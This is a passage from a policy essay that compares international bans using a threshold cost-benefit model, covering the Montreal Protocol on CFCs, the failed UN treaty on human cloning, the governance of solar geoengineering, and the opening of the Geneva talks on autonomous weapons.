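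The only outright prohibitions applied to trade with countries outside the treaty. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from those countries within a year of the treaty taking effect, and restrictions on products containing the chemicals were to follow.

The treaty also made it easier to tighten the limits than to relax them. Expert panels would review the evidence at least every four years. If the parties could not then reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting could order deeper cuts, provided they accounted for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the chemicals. The decision would bind every party, including those that had voted against it. Cancelling the 50% cut also took two-thirds of the votes, but the countries voting to cancel it had to account for two-thirds of consumption.

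Governments used these powers quickly. At meetings in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992, they sped up the schedule, added more chemicals, and turned the partial cut into a phase-out. The list eventually grew from 8 substances to more than 90. By 2005, industrialised countries had phased out the main ones or were still doing so, and developing countries had accepted schedules of their own.

### Why the United States wanted limits

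Within the Reagan administration, the Office of Management and Budget doubted the case for strict controls, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) favoured them. Sunstein credits the outcome mainly to a finding by the President's Council of Economic Advisers that controls would cost far less than expected and bring far greater benefits. Benedick instead emphasises a political blunder by the treaty's opponents, who claimed that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. The ridicule that followed led Reagan to back strong controls personally. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, which Sunstein quotes, gives most of the credit for the depth of the cuts to "an activist faction of U.S. officials" who held to an extreme position for months.

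Based on the figures, the activists appear to have had a strong case. The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) estimated the costs and benefits to the United States through 2075, in billions of 1985 dollars. The last column uses the decision threshold from the first section to show how likely the EPA's benefits had to be for the policy to break even, if the alternative was no benefit.

| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Break-even probability |
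|---|---|---|---|
| International CFC freeze | 3,314 | 7 | 0.2% |
| Montreal limits, many countries | 3,575 | 21 | 0.6% |
| Montreal limits, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1.5% |

An official who gave the EPA's forecast only a 2% chance of being right should still have wanted the limits, even if no other country joined. Because so low a chance was enough, Americans could disagree widely about the science and still reach the same decision.

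The EPA published these numbers in August 1988, so they cannot have influenced the signing, although Sunstein says the Council's earlier conclusion was broadly similar. Nearly all the benefit came from avoiding skin cancers, and the EPA expected about 3.7 million extra deaths among Americans born before 2075 if there were no controls. For someone who gave those future lives a tenth of the weight, the threshold for the Montreal limits would be about 6%. The EPA left out some costs, including temporary layoffs and unknown hazards from replacement chemicals.

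The freeze Europe wanted would have delivered about 93% of the benefits in the table, so on the models of the time the two sides were disagreeing about a fairly small part of the gain. The 1988 evidence changed this because it implied that just holding chlorine at its existing level would make the Antarctic hole permanent.

### Why Europe accepted them

European governments had the same scientific evidence and presumably faced a similar health risk, but reached a different conclusion. Benedick attributes this to commercial interests. He says European companies wanted to keep their dominant market position and their executives often sat on official delegations. He also says his team once found a European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. He was negotiating against these governments, so his account is not neutral, but it fits the fact that Europe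 could have met the early cuts fairly cheaply by restricting aerosols, as the United States had done in 1978.

The Community was also divided. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) notes that the past, present and future chairs of its environment ministers' committee drew up its positions. Once Britain was no longer among the three, the group could support stricter controls, although Britain could still block them in the full committee. The Community may therefore have moved partly because the countries drafting its positions had changed.

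A revisable treaty probably helped the doubters as well. Europe agreed to a freeze in 1989 and a 20% cut in 1993, with two scientific reviews due before the 50% cut in 1998. This schedule lowered the immediate cost of signing and gave governments time to learn. But the doubters also took a risk, because the other members could later impose deeper cuts on them. In March 1989, a year after the panel's report, the twelve Community governments agreed to ban the chemicals. We would expect this if their doubts had been sincere and better evidence had removed them. However, the cost of replacing CFCs was falling over the same period, so we cannot tell from the timing whether the evidence or the lower cost mattered more.

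### How much substitutes mattered

Sunstein, drawing on Parson, says American industry began to shift its position in 1986, apparently because it was making progress on safe substitutes. Benedick attributes the shift to growing scientific consensus and says the main breakthroughs in substitutes came after the treaty. In his account, companies knew from the treaty's limits that the CFC market would shrink, which made research into replacements profitable. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for CFC substitutes. AT&T and a small Florida company developed a solvent from citrus fruit to clean circuit boards.

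Dialogue Earth dates the technology earlier, reporting that DuPont identified HFC-134a, which became the leading alternative, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. But a company may not want to sell a chemical it knows how to make, especially while a cheaper one is legal. The most likely explanation is that early research convinced producers they could survive a limit, and the limit then gave them a reason to finish developing alternatives. Benedick says the final costs were much lower than predicted.

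Producers may also have seen a way to profit. The EPA estimated that scarcity would raise CFC prices enough for consumers to pay an extra $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion by 2000. CFC producers would receive that money if the government gave them production quotas.

The EPA's totals did not include the warming caused by the substitutes. Hydrofluorocarbons such as HFC-134a do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are greenhouse gases. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery* (2025) describes how countries are now phasing them down under the same treaty.

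### Trade restrictions, money and scientists

Smaller countries could have enjoyed a restored ozone layer while others paid for it, so American self-interest does not explain why so many of them joined. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation*, compares problems like this to a prisoner's dilemma. On that view, scientific consensus would not have been enough, and the treaty also had to change what countries gained by staying out. The trade restrictions did this by shrinking the markets open to outsiders. Once the main producers were members, a country outside the treaty could no longer sell them the chemicals, and in time it would also lose export markets for products such as refrigerators. The treaty took effect only after at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first members did not have to act alone.

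The trade restrictions did not persuade every country to join. For poorer countries, the main obstacle seems to have been who would pay. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The UK Foreign Office's 1990 print lists neither India nor China among the signatories and members, although the import ban was due to be in force by then. At the London meeting in June 1990, the parties agreed on a fund, initially $240 million, to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. Most of the world eventually joined.

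Haas gives more weight to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. He argues that they shaped the policies of the United States and DuPont, which changed the situation every other government faced. Some of Parson's activist officials may well have belonged to the same network, so the two explanations overlap. But European governments had access to the same research and resisted longer, which suggests scientists' influence depended on what a government stood to lose by listening to them.

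### Conditions that made ozone easier

Scientists could measure the harm early enough to change the limits. Within six months of the signing of the Montreal Protocol, they had confirmed ozone losses over populated regions and identified the cause. Scheduled reviews are much less useful if the first clear evidence of danger is a catastrophe.

The 1987 treaty also covered only eight chemicals. Consumers wanted refrigerators and spray cans, not CFCs, and could still have them after manufacturers replaced the CFCs inside. Many users of other technologies want the very capability that is dangerous, and they may have no harmless substitute.

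Finally, no country's security depended on CFCs. Armed forces used them, and the US Air Force sent observers to Montreal, according to UNEP's *Final Act* (1987), but a country that gave them up did not become easier to attack. Governments were therefore willing to rely on each other's annual reports and to sign before they had agreed on how to deal with violators. Researchers have since found signs that some countries may have increased production in breach of the rules. Such violations slow the ozone layer's recovery, but they do not give the violator a military advantage over countries that comply.

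## Human cloning at the United Nations, where a shared objection did not produce a treaty

In 2001, France and Germany asked the United Nations to draft a treaty against cloning people to produce children. Almost every government opposed the practice, and none had an industry that depended on it, whereas several had industries that depended on CFCs. Yet the talks ended in March 2005 without a treaty. The General Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration, with 84 of its 191 members voting in favor.

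### One technique with two uses

To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg cell with one from a body cell of the animal they want to copy. They then make the egg divide as a fertilised one would. Scottish researchers used this method to produce Dolly the sheep in 1996.

In reproductive cloning, a doctor would implant the resulting embryo in a woman, who would give birth to a child with almost the same genes as the person who supplied the body cell. In therapeutic cloning, also called research cloning, scientists instead take stem cells from the embryo after a few days, which destroys it. These cells can develop into any tissue in the body, and researchers hoped to use them against diseases such as Parkinson's.

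One objection to reproductive cloning was the danger to the child. In the first debate in February 2002, the American delegate warned of "enormous risks of bodily and developmental abnormalities", according to the United Nations press release *In Opening Debate on Human Cloning Ban, Some Speakers Urge Outright Prohibition*. Japan and Malaysia raised similar concerns. France added that cloning would let people fix a child's characteristics in advance, which it considered a denial of human dignity. Governments thus supported the same ban for different reasons, much as in Rawls's overlapping consensus.

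The argument about the child's safety does not apply to therapeutic cloning, which produces no child. Governments disagreed there about whether an embryo has the moral status of a person. In an October 2004 debate in the General Assembly's legal committee, Costa Rica argued that there was no essential difference between an embryo and an adult, and South Korea replied that an embryo only a few days old did not yet represent human life (United Nations, *Summary record of the 11th meeting*, 2005). No experiment could settle that disagreement, although animal experiments might one day show that cloning is safe enough for a child.

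### The French and German proposal

France and Germany wanted a treaty quickly because some scientists had announced that they would soon try to clone a child. Declarations by UNESCO and the World Health Organization already condemned the practice, but RFE/RL noted that they were not binding. The two governments left therapeutic cloning out of their proposal because they saw no chance of early agreement on it. In C-Fam's *UN Begins Considering “Clone and Kill” Convention*, Germany's legal adviser said that he was also concerned about therapeutic cloning, but called the narrow scope a "tactical consideration" because Germany wanted to stop the scientists first.

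In December 2001, the General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up a committee to prepare the treaty. The United Nations' *International convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings* (2001) lists Costa Rica, Italy and Spain among the sponsors of the draft resolution. All three later demanded a ban on both kinds of cloning, as did the United States.

Every speaker in a United Nations working group in September 2002 firmly opposed reproductive cloning, according to the group's report, *International convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings* (2002), but they disagreed about the scope of the treaty. Spain argued that nobody could enforce a ban on reproductive cloning alone, because reproductive cloning and cloning for research begin with the same procedure and differ only in what happens to the embryo. The United States had said earlier that once laboratories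 held stocks of cloned embryos, no inspector could stop someone from implanting one or detect the pregnancy. Spain also feared that governments would take a ban on only one kind of cloning as tacit acceptance of the other.

France and Germany tried to meet the second objection. Their revised text stated that the treaty would not authorise any other forms of cloning, and that the General Assembly would "favourably consider" negotiations on those forms once the first treaty was finished. Britain, which licensed therapeutic cloning, proposed changing "favourably" to "carefully". Supporters of a total ban therefore had good reason to doubt that a second treaty would follow.

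The working group also heard ideas for a compromise. One was to ban reproductive cloning permanently and therapeutic cloning for up to five years. Another was a single treaty that would let each state opt in or out of the rules on therapeutic cloning, but neither idea resolved the dispute.

### Two drafts and a vote to postpone

By autumn 2003, the legal committee had two competing drafts. Costa Rica's called for a treaty against all human cloning and had 45 sponsors, including the United States, Italy, Spain and Nigeria. Belgium's would have required states to ban reproductive cloning but let each decide whether to ban, suspend or regulate other forms. It had 14 sponsors, including Britain, China, Japan and Brazil.

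On 6 November, Iran spoke for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, a group of 57 mostly Muslim countries, and proposed postponing the subject for two years. Iran said it was not taking sides and wanted more time to find a consensus. Belgium supported the motion because a vote on either draft would be divisive. Uganda, a member of the Islamic group, objected that the matter was too urgent to wait. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions.

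The roll call in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* suggests that governments voted on the neutral motion to postpone according to which draft treaty they supported. All 14 sponsors of Belgium's draft voted to postpone, and none of the 45 sponsors of Costa Rica's did. Governments that had called a treaty urgent preferred to delay it, probably because they feared that Costa Rica's wider ban would win.

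Costa Rica took its case to the full General Assembly in December, and members agreed to shorten the delay to one year, as UN News' *General Assembly delays debate on reproductive cloning treaty by a year* (2003) reported. Britain said it would never join a treaty that banned therapeutic cloning worldwide.

The UN considered the same two drafts again in October 2004. Belgium's draft now required strict controls to prevent the results of therapeutic cloning from being used for reproductive cloning. China, which had wanted a treaty that did not cover therapeutic cloning, offered to include rules on how states should regulate it. Both changes addressed the fear that a partial ban would be unenforceable, but the supporters of a total ban did not accept them. They may have doubted that any controls would work. However, Costa Rica and others also considered it wrong to create embryos for research,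 however strictly it was controlled, so better verification could not have satisfied them.

The day before the next vote, AsiaNews' *UN to vote on cloning tomorrow* reported that 64 countries supported Costa Rica's draft and about 20 supported Belgium's, but neither side had enough votes to win, according to BioEd Online's *UN ditches cloning ban*. In November, Italy proposed a non-binding declaration instead, and the committee gave up on a treaty.

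### The declaration

The final text asked states to ban every form of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with "the protection of human life". "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", in which case the declaration condemns all cloning, or "to the extent that", which leaves each government to decide which forms are incompatible. China complained that the Chinese version had mistranslated the phrase.

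The phrase "human life" caused more trouble. An earlier version had said "human being", and Costa Rica called Italy's change "small but clever". Many governments that did not regard an embryo as a human being could hardly deny that it was alive and human.

On 18 February 2005, Belgium asked the legal committee to add an unqualified call to prohibit reproductive cloning and keep a qualified call to prohibit other forms. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 28th meeting* (2005) shows that the committee rejected this by 55 votes to 52, with 42 abstentions. Costa Rica and the United States voted against it even though they wanted to ban reproductive cloning. Honduras had warned that Belgium's amendments would bring more confrontation and undo the compromise. The committee did accept a reference to reproductive cloning in the preamble, which quoted UNESCO's declaration.

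The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent. The United Nations press release on the vote gives the reasons:

- Britain, India and the Netherlands voted no because the text could be read as a call to ban therapeutic cloning as well. China had the same concern. Britain, Japan and South Korea said the declaration would not change their policies.
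- Norway voted no because the text did not have the support of all states. Singapore complained that some governments had "hijacked" the effort to ban reproductive cloning.
- Many members of the Islamic group abstained because there was no consensus. South Africa also abstained, but read the text as compatible with therapeutic cloning.
- Costa Rica and Uganda voted yes to protect human life and dignity. Hungary wanted to send a message against the birth of cloned children, and Ethiopia hoped that money for cloning research would go to fighting AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

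Vague wording can attract support, but here it also lost the support of some governments, because after three years of argument they knew how the other side would interpret it.

### How a wider demand can block a shared one

The case is a problem for the view that parties only need to agree on a core prohibition. Governments opposed reproductive cloning for largely compatible reasons. But they also had to agree on the treaty's scope, and one group would accept a ban on reproductive cloning only if it covered therapeutic cloning too.

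Governments' disagreement about embryos does not fully explain why they did not agree on a treaty, because some that rejected therapeutic cloning at home did not insist on banning it everywhere. The table compares how governments voted with what they said about their own laws during the talks. The entry for the United States relies on The New Atlantis, which favoured a total ban and noted that the country had no ban of its own.

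| State | Law at home at the time | Vote in March 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Banned both kinds of cloning | No |
| Norway | Banned both | No |
| France | Banned both, but allowed some embryo research for five years | No |
| Germany | Banned cloning | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Banned reproductive cloning and licensed therapeutic cloning | No |
| United States | No national ban on either | Yes |

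France explained that a treaty would work only if every state joined, and that there was no consensus on therapeutic cloning. France could ban the practice at home without asking others to do the same. Singapore likewise argued that the two drafts were not opposites, because Belgium's did not require anyone to allow therapeutic cloning.

A government that regards embryos as people, however, would see letting each state decide as letting some states kill people for research. Such a government might reject the narrow treaty even if it expected no better one, because signing could seem to approve the research cloning it left to each state. In the threshold model, this apparent approval adds to *c*, the cost of the ban, even though the government has no use for reproductive cloning.

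A government could also refuse a narrow treaty as a bargaining tactic. Suppose it values a treaty against reproductive cloning at 3 and a treaty against all cloning at 10, and believes that the first would end talks on the second. It does better to refuse the first if it thinks holding out gives it more than a 30% chance of getting the second. Costa Rica's draft had many sponsors, which may have made this gamble look reasonable.

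But a majority in the General Assembly cannot make a state sign a treaty. Britain said in 2004 that it would neither negotiate nor sign a total ban, so winning the vote would probably have produced a treaty without several of the countries doing the research. Belgium warned against such a "symbolic victory". Belgium's side also limited its own options by insisting on a treaty that nearly all states would join. A smaller group could have concluded a narrow treaty, as members of the Council of Europe had already done with a protocol against human cloning in 1998.

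Conflicting interests also played some part. India complained that richer countries already restricted its access to technology, and Nigeria feared that researchers would seek embryos from developing countries. Neither concern gave a government a reason to permit reproductive cloning, so these interests affected the negotiations mainly through the dispute about the treaty's scope.

The negotiators at Montreal had also started with a limited list, but they had agreed on a procedure for reviewing and tightening the limits later. France and Germany offered only a promise to consider further talks. A stronger commitment might have reassured supporters of a total ban, but it would probably have lost the support of Britain, which did not intend to give up therapeutic cloning.

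### National laws without a treaty

One reply is that the treaty was unnecessary, because an informal norm against reproductive cloning, backed by national laws, may have had the same effect. At the start of the talks, Liechtenstein warned that relying on national governments would be uncertain, uncoordinated and too slow, and thought that someone would probably try to clone a person in 2002. More than twenty years later, there is no credible evidence that a cloned child has been born.

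Several dozen states now prohibit reproductive cloning, far fewer than the full UN membership. The exact number depends on what counts as a prohibition. During the talks, Japan already had a law that made reproductive cloning a punishable offence, while India relied on ethical guidelines for medical research. Russia and Israel had adopted bans that initially lasted five years. The French law of August 2004 also applied to French citizens and residents who cloned someone abroad, including in countries without a ban. A treaty could have covered more such cases, since France and Germany had wanted common rules on penalties, jurisdiction and monitoring.

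The absence of cloned children is weak evidence that the norm restrains anyone, because few people want to clone a child and the procedure is difficult and dangerous. South Korea told the legal committee in 2004 that the problems with cloning animals made success with humans virtually impossible. If the technique became safe, the argument about the child's health would no longer apply, and the norm would depend on objections to cloning itself.

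National bans are also easier to maintain on reproductive cloning than on many other technologies, because a government that bans it does not become poorer or less secure if a neighbour allows it. The government can enforce its ban without first checking that others have done the same, so a treaty adds less than it would where each state's restraint depends on everyone else's.

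## Solar geoengineering, where use and prohibition may both be dangerous

Solar geoengineering covers methods of cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Some governments see these methods as a threat to the whole planet, while others want to keep them available in case the climate gets much worse. A ban might itself cause a catastrophe. Hardly anyone thought that about limits on CFCs or a ban on reproductive cloning, although those could cost money or hold back research.

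### How it would work and what could go wrong

Most research concerns stratospheric aerosol injection, which means spraying reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions do something similar. Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption cooled the world by about 0.5°C for a few years, according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*. The particles stay up for only 12 to 18 months, so someone would have to keep replacing them.

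Solar geoengineering is meant to limit warming that is already under way. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing by the UK Parliament's science office, puts global warming at 1.4°C by 2025 and at around 2°C by 2050 if emissions stay on their current path. Stratospheric aerosol injection would be cheaper and technically easier than other ways of reflecting sunlight. But it would not remove carbon dioxide, so the underlying problem would continue to grow.

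Stopping the spraying suddenly would be dangerous. If a war or political crisis ended it after decades of further emissions, the warming it had masked would return within a few years. The effects of spraying would also vary by region. Climate models suggest that parts of sub-Saharan Africa could lose rainfall, according to GSMinfo's *Вчені змоделювали, що буде, якщо людство спробує охолодити Землю*. Whoever controlled the spraying would also set the temperature for everyone else, which could lead to conflict.

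The science is far from settled. In an interview in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026), the head of a group that promotes research discussed a factor-of-two disagreement about basic aerosol physics. According to POST, aerosol injection used alongside other climate policies might reduce risk globally while increasing it in some regions. If so, governments that disagree about whether it would help or harm them could both be right.

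### An early moratorium and an unratified amendment

In October 2010, more than 190 parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place "until there is an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities". C&EN's *Countries Agree To Ban Geoengineering* reported that the decision exempted small studies in controlled settings and that the United States was not a party to the convention.

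The agreement was probably easy to reach because nobody was ready to use the technology, so governments gave up almost nothing by forbidding it. It also left "adequate" undefined, so governments that wanted a permanent ban and those that wanted time for research could both accept the text. As with Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, problems arise when the wording does not settle a case. In *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (2026), Mary Church, a campaigner at the Center for International Environmental Law, argues that the moratorium already rules out outdoor experiments. Britain, which is a party, is funding five small ones and says it supports research that complies with international rules.

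In 2013, the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, adopted a second rule, an amendment on marine geoengineering that was meant to be binding. It would forbid fertilising the ocean to grow algae that absorb carbon dioxide, except for approved research, and would let the parties add other marine techniques later. But two-thirds of the parties must accept the amendment before it takes effect, and a decade later only a handful had done so. Even if it took effect, it would not cover spraying in the stratosphere.

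### Two failed attempts to commission a study

Switzerland has twice asked the UN Environment Assembly to take a first step towards common rules. The assembly normally decides by consensus, so a few determined opponents can stop a resolution.

In March 2019, Switzerland and about ten other countries, including Mexico, South Korea and Mali, proposed an assessment of solar geoengineering and of methods for removing carbon dioxide from the air. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition. They called the proposal premature and said the IPCC would assess the subject anyway. In Climate Home News' *US and Saudi Arabia block geoengineering governance push*, two unnamed observers said both countries opposed it because they wanted to remain free to use geoengineering and continue producing fossil fuels.

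Switzerland reduced its request to a compilation of existing research and UN decisions, but Chemnick reported in *Geoengineering* (2019) that this also failed to win consensus. Observers who were in Nairobi disagree about why. In the Salata Institute's *Perspectives on the UNEA resolution*, a collection of expert comments, Duncan McLaren wrote that the American and Saudi side had rejected every compromise. Matthias Honegger thought that the United States was ready to accept the final version, which left out the precautionary principle, but that the European Union was not.

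Several contributors blamed Switzerland for combining solar geoengineering with carbon removal, which carries quite different risks. The next draft, in February 2024, covered only solar geoengineering and proposed a scientific expert group, but it also failed. The table gives the positions of the three main blocs, with quotations recorded in *Solar Radiation Modification resolution withdrawn at UNEA-6* (Chatterjee, 2024).

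| Bloc | What it wanted | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| African Group, with support from Mexico, Colombia, Fiji, Pakistan and Vanuatu | A reference to non-use, and an assessment of risks only | "severe and maybe even existential risks to Africa and to the world" |
| United States and Saudi Arabia, often with Japan | No reference to non-use, and an assessment of risks and benefits | Policy should "not get ahead of science" (United States) |
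| European Union, with Norway | The precautionary principle, and a broad study of risks and possible restrictions | "Deeply concerned about the risks posed by field experiments" |

All sides in the negotiations agreed that geoengineering should not distract from cutting emissions. The last compromise proposed was only to explore whether the UN needed a repository of information. *A paradigm shift?*, by Biermann and Gupta, describes mistrust about how broad the repository would be and who would supply the information.

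The African Group's part in this is disputed. Hassan (2024), in *A Controversial SRM Resolution Was Withdrawn at UNEA-6*, recalls that the group did not oppose a resolution and itself proposed a repository with submissions from member states. She attributes the failure mainly to a lack of time and expertise. The political scientist Joshua Horton says the group refused any arrangement that drew on submissions from states more open to the technology, and that this was a key reason Switzerland gave up. They may be describing different stages of the talks.

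Nobody proposed a resolution on the subject when the assembly met again in December 2025. The next session will be in December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7*.

### The proposal for a non-use agreement

Outside the assembly, positions have become firmer. In July 2025, African environment ministers declared their "unequivocal rejection" of solar geoengineering and called for a non-use agreement, but not a ban on research. In April 2026, according to Church, the Council of the EU called for a moratorium on deployment that would reinforce the 2010 decision. A month later, a working paper from the UN Environment Programme concluded that the science did not support solar geoengineering as a viable climate solution, but recommended more research.

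The idea of a non-use agreement comes from a 2022 appeal that more than 500 scholars have signed. Its supporters argue that only years of large-scale use, not small experiments, could show how the technology would affect the climate. They also doubt that any institution could govern the technology fairly for as long as it would have to run. Biermann and Gupta expect a few powerful countries to control it and wealthy ones to use it as an excuse for delaying emissions cuts.

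They have similar worries about research, because laboratories, companies and investors that depend on a technology may push for its use, whatever the first researchers intended. The start-up Stardust Solutions had raised $75 million and hoped to be ready for worldwide operations within a decade. In May 2026, it dropped its plan to run outdoor tests that spring and said it would run them only with a government that set the rules.

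Edward Parson, whose history of the ozone negotiations was mentioned earlier, is among the critics. He writes in SRM360's *African Ministers Reject SRM* that a coordinated promise not to use the technology might be helpful. But he objects to the 2022 proposal because it would also bar public funding for research and some international discussions, leaving governments unable to make an informed choice. He considers this especially risky for countries vulnerable to climate change.

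Parson also doubts how much thought the African ministers gave the matter. Their statement was one of 63 resolutions in a declaration, and two campaign groups celebrated it almost two weeks before it was final. Aarti Gupta, who helped start the 2022 appeal, instead sees consistent leadership by the countries most at risk, and counts nearly sixty governments that have spoken out against the technology. The ministers took the same position in 2023 and defended it in the 2024 talks, so campaigners may well have supplied the statement's wording but not created the ministers' opposition.

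As with cloning, a narrow ban seems to have wider support than a broad one. Parson and the Council of the EU could both accept some restraint on use. But Church calls a moratorium that allows outdoor experiments a "Trojan horse", much as supporters of a total cloning ban feared that a partial ban would legitimise the cloning it still allowed.

Both sides invoke precaution, which illustrates Sunstein's objection that the precautionary principle can support either side, depending on which danger is named first. The African Group cited the principle when it objected to a technology nobody has shown to be safe. The Swiss government used it in a white paper to argue for keeping a wide range of options open, including research on geoengineering. In 2010, Bart Gordon, who chaired the US House science committee and opposed deployment, warned that failing to understand the options was itself "a threat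 to biodiversity and human welfare".

### The threshold model with a danger on each side

In the basic model, a party accepts a ban if *p* × *r* × *L*, the expected loss it averts, is greater than its cost *c*. For solar geoengineering, *c* has two parts. One is the ordinary cost *k*, such as abandoned research. The other is the danger of going without the technology. Let *q* be the probability that the ban leads to a climate catastrophe that injection would have prevented, and *M* the loss if that happens. Then

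*c* = *k* + *q* × *M*,

and the value of the ban to the party is

*V* = *p* × *r* × *L* − *k* − *q* × *M*.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Each catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and the ban would halve the risk from geoengineering at an ordinary cost of 2 units.

| Party | Danger from use (*p*) | Danger from the ban (*q*) | Expected loss averted | Cost (*c*) | Value of the ban (*V*) |
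|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 0.5% | 20 | 7 | +13 |
| B | 4% | 5% | 20 | 52 | −32 |
| C | 20% | 5% | 100 | 52 | +48 |

A and B agree exactly on how dangerous geoengineering is, but A wants the ban and B thinks it would do far more harm than good. Their decision thresholds are 1.4% and 10.4%. Asking them only about the technology's risks would not reveal this disagreement.

Lowering the ban's ordinary cost would win over most sceptics in the basic model, but not B, which would still lose 30 if that cost fell to zero. A could not buy B's consent either, because it would have to pay at least 32 for a ban worth 13 to it. The ban would be worth that payment only to a party as worried as C.

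Agreeing that the stakes are enormous doesn't help the two parties agree on a ban. If both catastrophes were ten times worse, A would value the ban at +148 and B at −302, so emphasising the size of the catastrophes would only widen the disagreement.

A temporary ban is more promising. Suppose B thinks that over the next ten years the danger from use is 1% and the danger from a ban is 0.1%, because nobody could safely deploy the technology that soon. The ban would then avert an expected loss of 5 and impose a loss of 3, so B would accept it. This fits the 2010 moratorium, which was to last only until the science improved.

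But the parties would still have to decide whether to allow research during the moratorium. B may fear that a ban on research would raise *q* by leaving the world unprepared when the ten years are up, while A may fear that ten years of research would raise *p* by making use more likely. They could agree on every estimate for the next decade and still reject each other's version of the moratorium.

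The model also assumes that a ban which half works removes half the danger from use. It could remove less than half if cautious governments obeyed and reckless ones did not. The ban would then mostly prevent careful uses, and the world would keep much of the danger while losing the possible protection.

### Risk, interests or distrust

Neither Swiss draft would have prohibited anything, but governments still fought over who would carry out a study. In 2024, the United States and Japan wanted the World Climate Research Programme to do the work. The European Union objected that the programme's parent body, the World Meteorological Organization, would "look at the benefits mostly". Biermann and Gupta add that a leading geoengineering researcher co-chaired the programme's project on the subject, which alarmed some delegations. If governments had disagreed only about *p* and *q*, most should have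 welcomed a study, since each would expect the evidence to support its own view.

That looks more like distrust than disagreement about risk, except among people who believe that research makes deployment more likely. They consider a study part of the danger, so they have a reason to refuse it even if they trust the scientists.

Interests clearly mattered as well. In 2019, the United States insisted on leaving the assessment to the IPCC, although it had refused to "welcome" an IPCC report the year before. The Biden administration also resisted references to a moratorium and to non-use in 2024, so a motive more lasting than the Trump administration's hostility to climate policy seems likely. The United States may, for example, have wanted to keep its options open.

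African governments have their own interests because a technology that others control could harm their regions. Two governments might accept the same forecast and still want opposite things if one expects to lose rainfall and the other expects cooler summers. Better regional forecasts could therefore make agreement harder, as happened in Kolstad's two-country model when the countries learned the benefits.

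A recent role-playing exercise at Queen Mary University of London also points to distrust. GSMinfo reports that scientists, military officers and former officials played governments, companies and campaigners over three rounds. The American and Chinese teams refused rules that might restrict their own research or help the other side. They accused each other of running secret programmes, sometimes without cause, and news of climate disasters barely changed their positions. The exercise is weak evidence because its designers put suspicious research flights into the scenario.

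On balance, distrust and interests probably explain most of the failure to agree on a study. Risk disagreement would matter more if governments negotiated a lasting non-use treaty, because they would then have to decide how dangerous it is to give the technology up. Some evidence could separate the causes:

- Governments could offer the same study under a panel that the African Group, the European Union and the United States chose together. If the objections disappeared, distrust was the obstacle.
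- Researchers could ask scientific advisers in each bloc for private estimates of *p* and *q*. If the advisers gave similar answers while their governments took opposite positions, risk disagreement could not be the main cause.
- A state that says it has no plans to deploy could be offered a ten-year ban on use that leaves research alone. Britain is in that position. A refusal would suggest that it wanted to keep the option, or doubted that others would comply.
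- If better models showed little danger to African rainfall and African governments still rejected the technology, their objection probably concerns who controls it, or whether anyone should.

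## Autonomous weapons and thirteen years of talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapons system picks its own targets, so the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will strike, or where and when (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

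These talks differ from those over CFCs or cloning because a country that gives up an effective weapon while its rivals keep it becomes easier to attack. The CCW also decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. On 21 November 2026, after arguing through the night, the parties agreed to spend two more years on an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

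Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and these guns fit most definitions of an autonomous weapon. A drone that a pilot steers by video does not fit them, however deadly it is. Some newer drones are harder to classify because their software can find a target and then either wait for a person's approval or attack without it.

### Which objections depend on a forecast

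Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), made two different arguments in interviews around the November conference. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), she warned that today's systems cannot interpret a scene as a person can, and may attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. In Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026), she objected to an algorithm making life-and-death decisions at all, and said this was "not something that you can fix with better technology".

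The first argument is a forecast that better sensors could prove wrong. The second does not depend on any probability, so there is no level of probability at which its conclusion would change.

The moral argument has critics too. An artillery officer who shells a wood does not choose which of the soldiers in it will die, and few people think that this alone makes artillery immoral. One could also say that a human decides to kill when switching the weapon on. Supporters of a ban would probably reply that the officer knows where the shells will land a few seconds later, while the user of an autonomous weapon may be handing over a choice that has not yet arisen. Their position is harder to defend if the machines turn out to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, because anyone who still wants the ban then has to accept that more civilians will die as a result.

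Hinds also said that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. This objection depends partly on a forecast of how predictably the weapons will behave. A court can hold a commander responsible for the result of launching a predictable weapon, but if the weapon behaves unpredictably, the court may struggle to establish that the commander intended or foresaw what happened.

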